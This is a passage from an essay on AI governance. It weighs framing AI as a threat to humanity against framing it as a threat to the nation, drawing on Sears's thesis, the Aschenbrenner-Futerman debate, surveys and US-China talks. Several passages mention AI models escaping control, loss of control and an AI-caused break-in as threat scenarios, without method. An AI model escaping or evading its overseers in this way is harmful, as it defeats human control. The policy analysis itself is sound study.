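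Even if a court accepts the Commission's reading, the regulator will have to wait for a model to escape before it can act. That may be good enough for a hacked website, which its owners can repair, but it is much less useful against a danger that could become irreversible before a regulator opens a case. A rule against that kind of danger has to apply while a company is still training the model. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, which a product-safety regulator would normally consider.

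## Would it help to say that AI threatens humanity rather than the nation?

Governments have mostly limited AI after somebody suffered harm or when a rival stood to gain. A limit on training would need support before either happened, and some campaigners hope to win it by describing everyone as a possible victim. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as threat logic applied to the whole species. They contrast it with statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Those scientists also warn that humanity could be at risk, but they ask for research and international rules, which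 is closer to risk logic.

Nathan Sears supplied most of the evidence on whether such appeals move governments.

### Ten warnings

Sears was a Canadian political scientist. He defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), though other scholars cite it as a 2023 work. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, before he could turn the thesis into a book. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces its abstract.

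He asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species. There is no world government to declare an emergency for humanity, so in his view the great powers decide among themselves whether a danger counts as one. Their leaders hear two accounts of the same danger. They may agree to restrain themselves together if they accept that it threatens humanity, but if they accept that it threatens the nation, because a rival may exploit it, each government looks after its own power.

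Sears thought that three conditions decide which account leaders accept: how stable the distribution of power is, how much the domestic groups on each side influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. The appeal to humanity fails when these conditions make fear of "the Other" greater than fear of the common danger. He called this outcome macrosecuritization failure, in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue warns that it threatens humanity's existence and proposes an extraordinary remedy, but states do too little to make humanity safe.

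The thesis covers three cases in detail: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. It covers seven others more briefly. The verdicts below follow Deogin's summary, which lists some of the successes as only partial.

| Warning | Verdict | What the great powers had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Their own atomic bombs |
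| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success | Very little, since they kept their arsenals |
| Biological weapons | Success | Weapons that American officials thought useless |
| Ozone hole | Success | CFCs, which had substitutes on the way |
| Nuclear winter | Success | Part of very large arsenals |
| Global warming | Failure | Cheap fossil fuels |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | All their nuclear weapons |
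| AI | Failure | A possible lead in a useful technology |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Fossil fuels, and sooner |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Land, timber and fish |

The last column is not from Sears. The great powers gave up little in the four successes and would have given up a great deal in the six failures, so the size of the sacrifice separates successes from failures about as well as his theory does. Anyone filling in the column already knows how each case ended, which may make the fit look better than it is. Still, a campaigner who credits the ozone agreement to warnings that humanity was at risk has to explain why the same kind of warning did so little for the climate.

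The ten cases also cover only six separate dangers, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Sears's three conditions can combine in eight ways if each can either help or hinder, and three detailed cases can cover at most three of those. The verdict on AI was early, because Sears defended the thesis a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government had heard anyone describe AI as a threat to human survival.

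### What counts as a success

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had hoped to work with Nathan Sears, writes in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) that he would have pressed Sears on his choice of successes. He doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among them, since the Soviet Union cheated on it with the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also asks why Sears left out the limits on missile defence, which he considers an excellent example of cooperation between great powers.

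Both questions are more serious than Belfield's friendly tone suggests. Like the non-proliferation treaty, both agreements served the national security of the governments that wrote them. If they count as successes, the leaders who produced them were thinking about the nation. Gideon Futerman, who published *Against Aschenbrenner* under the name Deogin and later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, relies heavily on Sears's thesis, but even he has conceded that Sears's definition of failure is "quite slippery" and that states might act effectively even if the appeal to humanity had failed.

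Nuclear winter is a better case for Sears. In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from any target. An attacker might therefore starve even if nobody fired back. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader two years later, said long afterwards that the research had been a great stimulus to act. But the Pentagon used the same warning about the species to support policies it already wanted, telling Congress in 1985 that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for President Reagan's planned missile shield. The large cuts in warheads came later, and the end of the Cold War was a major reason for them.

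Rivalry may also explain both the national-security language and the failure to reach agreement. When two powers fear each other, their leaders naturally speak of national survival and find it hard to agree. The dates fit this explanation. The Baruch Plan failed as the Cold War was starting. Washington and Moscow accepted the biological weapons ban and the missile defence treaty in 1972, when relations had improved, and the ozone agreement came in 1987, when they were improving again. Sears partly allowed for this by listing the distribution of power among his conditions. But campaigners can do less about that condition, since a slogan can influence domestic groups and leaders' beliefs much more easily than it can change the balance of power.

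Climate change shows that rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, when the Cold War was ending and the chief rivals had less reason to fear each other than at any time since 1945. The negotiations still produced a convention without binding cuts in emissions. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the same readiness to live with the danger there as in the atomic talks of the 1940s. That readiness would weaken an appeal to humanity even among friendly states.

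### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

The best-known argument for the national framing of AI is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. He expected AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and then make ten years of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He thought whoever owned the resulting superintelligence would have a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He worried most that China or another adversary would steal the automated researcher just before this rapid progress began.

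He did not think a treaty could prevent the race. A government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might leave it behind for good. Any agreement would therefore be unstable, because "breakout", in which one party rushes to build what it had promised not to, would be too easy and too tempting.

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his estimate of how fast AI will progress. If a state cheated for three months before the others noticed and resumed work at the same pace, at today's speed it would be three months ahead, which rivals could probably tolerate. If ten years of progress fit into one, it would be the equivalent of two and a half years ahead. The atomic plan of 1946 aimed to give neighbours perhaps a year's warning if a government cheated, and Aschenbrenner expected nothing close to that for AI.

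He concluded that the democracies had to stay well in front and that the American government would end up running the work. He argued that a large lead would also help with safety, because a country one or two years ahead could take an extra six months to make sure that superintelligence did what its makers intended, while a country only two months ahead could not. He thought that once an American victory was certain, Washington should offer China a deal in which it shared the peaceful benefits and both countries accepted rules against proliferation.

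Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Aschenbrenner also founded an AI investment firm, which may have influenced his views. That is a reason to check his premises, some of which are easier to check now than in 2024. So far, American companies have raced to develop AI without the government taking over the work.

### Does the story create the race?

Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the future he claimed to describe. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity. In Futerman's reading, Aschenbrenner treats China as the enemy, whereas a writer trying to protect humanity would have treated superintelligence as the enemy. Once leaders believe their nation's survival depends on supremacy in AI, he argues,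 they will race even if nobody is racing against them, as Americans did during the missile gap.

He also doubts that a country would use its lead to work on safety. Officials who won their budget by warning about a rival would keep thinking in terms of supremacy, and someone would have to undo the securitization that produced the lead before the country could turn to safety. Scientists who worried about the consequences would lose influence, as they did after 1945.

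Futerman thinks a pause is more achievable than Aschenbrenner does. A moratorium on advanced AI would affect far fewer people than drastic cuts in emissions. Leading AI companies have also said publicly that their products might threaten humanity, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did. And if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power that saw its rival getting close to building it would have reason to attack first. Neither side could then count on winning, so both might prefer not to build it. Futerman adds that it helps that neither side has superintelligence yet, because the existing American bomb was one of the obstacles in 1946.

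His argument about money has not held up well. He reasoned that if Aschenbrenner was right about the enormous cost, only a government facing a security emergency would pay it, so avoiding the emergency would delay development by many years. Companies have since paid most of it because they hope to sell services, so much of the race would be going on even without national-security talk.

Stephen Clare, who works on AI governance, objected that incentives rather than narratives drive states. On this view, a critic has to show that Aschenbrenner's factual claims are false, such as his claims that a pause would be unstable and that a Western lead would better protect free expression, rather than complain that he chose the wrong story. Aschenbrenner had also said that he did not know which values were right, and that he wanted democracies to win in the hope that free societies would leave room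 for many values, not because their own were better.

Futerman's essay gives two answers. The first is that incentives depend partly on stories, because governments act on what they perceive as threats, and people construct those perceptions. A state may tolerate deadly smoke from a neighbour but go to war over a less deadly missile. The second accepts Aschenbrenner's picture of states that seek power and fear each other. Even then, the danger of a first strike gives both sides a reason to hold back, and good surveillance could let each check on the other.

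The two positions are closer than they look, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A state is considering whether to cheat on an agreement to pause. It values undetected success at 10 and honouring the agreement at 0, and it would lose 2 if inspectors caught it in time. Cheating is worse than honouring the agreement only if the chance of detection is above 83 percent, since 10/(10 + 2) = 0.83. Now suppose its leaders come to believe that, if undetected, they would have a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, an outcome they value at −40. Undetected cheating is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, and a 56 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it.

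The belief has changed the incentive, as Futerman says it can, but the agreement still depends on inspectors, as Clare would expect. The calculation leaves out each side's fear that the other will cheat, which Aschenbrenner thought would be as destructive as the temptation to cheat. It also assumes that both governments hold the belief. If only Washington were persuaded, it would still take an 83 percent chance of detection to keep Beijing from cheating.

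Even governments that accept the danger may never find a good moment to stop. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post summarising *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development. Companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The post applies this to any actor who discounts the future. It also suggests that control over AI may come gradually and may not last, contrary to the common assumption that AI will be dangerous only until someone learns to control it. Nuclear weapons, by comparison, stay dangerous for as long as states keep them. If control is gradual and impermanent, each further step could look like a small risk, and decision-makers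 would have to weigh a warning about the whole species against a profit available this year.

Some people who share Futerman's fears still think that the national-security establishment is the only audience worth persuading. One reader of his essay argued in 2024 that a Republican administration would dismiss talk of AI safety but might listen to defence officials. Futerman answered that pessimism about a pause was no reason to support an approach with such a poor record, and that Republicans cared about other things too. Events in June 2026 suggest the reader had a point, since security officials persuaded a Republican administration to restrict Anthropic's strongest models. But the restriction only limited who could use the models, which fell some way short of what either of them wanted.

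### National measures that protect other people

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that whom people describe as threatened matters less than what they identify as the threat and what they do about it. A government worried only that AI could help someone attack its own population with a disease might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. Both measures would also protect people in other countries. Most governments also want to remain the only ones able to use large-scale violence in their territory, so they have a selfish reason to keep such abilities from terrorists.

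Campaigners could therefore press governments to deal with the shared danger at home first, since existing state institutions can act sooner than a group of states, and then to negotiate over what they could not handle alone. The biological weapons treaty followed that order. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) reaches a related conclusion about nuclear weapons, that states will make the survival of humanity a working principle only if they see it as part of their own national security. He adds that the routines of deterrence give states a stable sense of identity, which makes them reluctant to disarm even when the weapons endanger them.

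The sequence fails if the government wants the dangerous capability for itself. A state that fears engineered disease loses little by forbidding its companies to build models that help create diseases, but one that fears falling behind in cyber-attack has to forbid something its own agencies use. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge this, and expect national framing to encourage militarization, heavier spending and, in an extreme case, a strike on a rival's data centres.

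They prefer to treat AI through risk logic and eventually as ordinary politics, because regulators can keep managing a risk for decades without an enemy or an emergency. They admit that a society that is always managing risks may come to feel permanently unsafe and accept more surveillance of itself. They also concede that ordinary politics probably could not produce a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability, and that such a system would need securitization first.

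The concession weakens their recommendation for anyone who fears catastrophe, because the rules that Europe and the American states have based on risk logic still let companies train ever more capable models. Risk logic may well be the better way to govern chatbots and hiring software, but a government that wanted to stop a training run would need stronger powers. The Copenhagen School would expect it to seek those powers by declaring an emergency.

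### Who gets to speak for humanity?

Declaring an emergency on behalf of humanity also gives someone power. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) responds to a 2020 article in which Sears argued that governments needed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity, because policies built on national security could make the worst dangers worse.

Hobson and Corry welcome the article as the first serious attempt to connect research on human extinction with theories of security, but they raise three worries about it. First, "humanity" sounds neutral, but people have often used the word, like "civilisation", in ways that excluded those they called savages. Second, speaking of a single humanity hides great differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it. Third, combining risk with security removes a natural stopping point, because an emergency against an enemy can end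 when the enemy is defeated, but an emergency against everything that might someday go wrong has no obvious end. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world hypothesis" leads him to consider worldwide surveillance as a defence against cheap weapons of mass destruction.

Hobson and Corry worry mainly about power. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whether it protects a state or the planet. They reply that this logic developed alongside sovereign states, secrecy and armies, so applying it to the planet may bring those along. The most powerful states would then pursue their own interests and call them humanity's.

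The American plan for atomic energy looked much like this from Moscow. Futerman's proposal has a milder form of the same weakness, because he imagines that an "implicit threat of force" would help hold a moratorium together, and few countries can make such a threat. Belfield quotes a 2020 message in which Sears himself asked who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitted that his own work had smoothed over differences.

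Hobson and Corry give reasons to be suspicious, but they do not show that warnings about extinction have yet led to any such abuse, or say how states should deal with a danger that they all really do share. A ban on the largest training runs would also burden the world's population much less than Bostrom's surveillance would, because only a few companies could currently break it. If training a dangerous model became cheap, enforcing the ban would start to require similar surveillance.

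Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a different charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), that talk of national survival has made the country's defences less reliable. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and weapons work to risk thresholds, which state how often a system may fail and with what consequences. For an aircraft system whose failure would destroy the plane, the usual limit is about one failure in a billion flight hours. Governments have agreed on no such figures for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations filled the gap with vaguer standards of their own, which they justified by citing an arms race and speculative dangers to human existence. They call this "safety revisionism" and argue that it has made it easier to put general-purpose models into military systems where older rules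 would have barred them.

Events since then support the arms-race half of the charge, because Hegseth's "AI-first" memorandum put speed ahead of alignment. The existential-danger half is harder to confirm. Hegseth did not appeal to human extinction, and Anthropic, which has warned of catastrophe as strongly as any large developer, lost its Pentagon work because it would not lift its conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that Anthropic had already put its models on classified networks, and that its idea of safety left ordinary reliability out of the argument. But they work from documents and cannot show which standards the armed forces would have applied if nobody had mentioned extinction.

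### What the public hears

Critics of extinction talk often say that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about the catastrophe AI might cause, its present effects on society, or its benefits.

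The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. The two messages therefore seem able to coexist, at least over the short time a survey takes. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate dangers than existential ones, which suggests that the public is less worried about extinction than about everyday harm. But a smaller worry about a much larger loss might still be enough to win support for a law.

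Hoes and Gilardi did not include a message about China or national security. But in several surveys, pollsters have asked Americans to choose between speed and caution, and have mentioned the AI race in the question or soon after it.

| Poll | Sample | Favoured caution | Favoured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, mid-2024 | About 1,000 Americans | 50% wanted the US to use its lead to stop any country building a powerful system, through safety rules and testing | 23% wanted to build as fast as possible to outpace China |
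| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% wanted rules on safety and data security even if development slowed | 9% wanted the fastest development even with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 5% preferred fast development with little regulation |

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for caution, and the wording of their questions may have favored their side. Gallup's survey is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to carry on the work of his national security commission. That group worries about losing to China, yet the survey's result was the second most lopsided of the three.

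None of these polls randomly assigned people to different arguments, so they cannot show whether a warning about humanity persuades better than a warning about the nation. They show that mentioning China does not, by itself, make most Americans want to hurry AI development. In the 2010 climate experiment, the security article made the most doubtful readers angriest. A security message about AI could backfire in a similar way, but none of these studies tested that.

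The polls are also a poor guide to what governments will do. Large majorities had favoured rules for at least a year when Congress was still arguing over whether to override the states' rules. Sears's condition about domestic groups probably matters more than average opinion, since a company that spends heavily on lobbying, or an official who briefs the president, has a kind of influence that four-fifths of a Gallup sample do not.

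### Two names for one dialogue

China and the United States have been trying to talk about the dangers of AI since 2024. Their officials met in Geneva that May, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. In November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only that use and did not limit which models either country could build.

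In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). According to the American account, both sides adopted Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

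An incident channel is a fair test of the idea that a common danger can bring rivals together. The Hugging Face break-in in July had shown both governments a danger that came from the AI and not from each other, and they responded with a way to exchange information. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but both sides kept adding missiles. The day after the channel was announced, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

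This is about what Sears's theory would lead us to expect. Leaders who accept a shared danger but still fear the rival more will cooperate where it doesn't set them back in the race. A mutual limit on training would be far more surprising, and it would support people who want AI presented as a threat to everyone. But it would not settle the disagreement between Clare and Futerman, because Clare could say that the July break-in had changed both governments' incentives, and Futerman could say that it had finally given them a common enemy.
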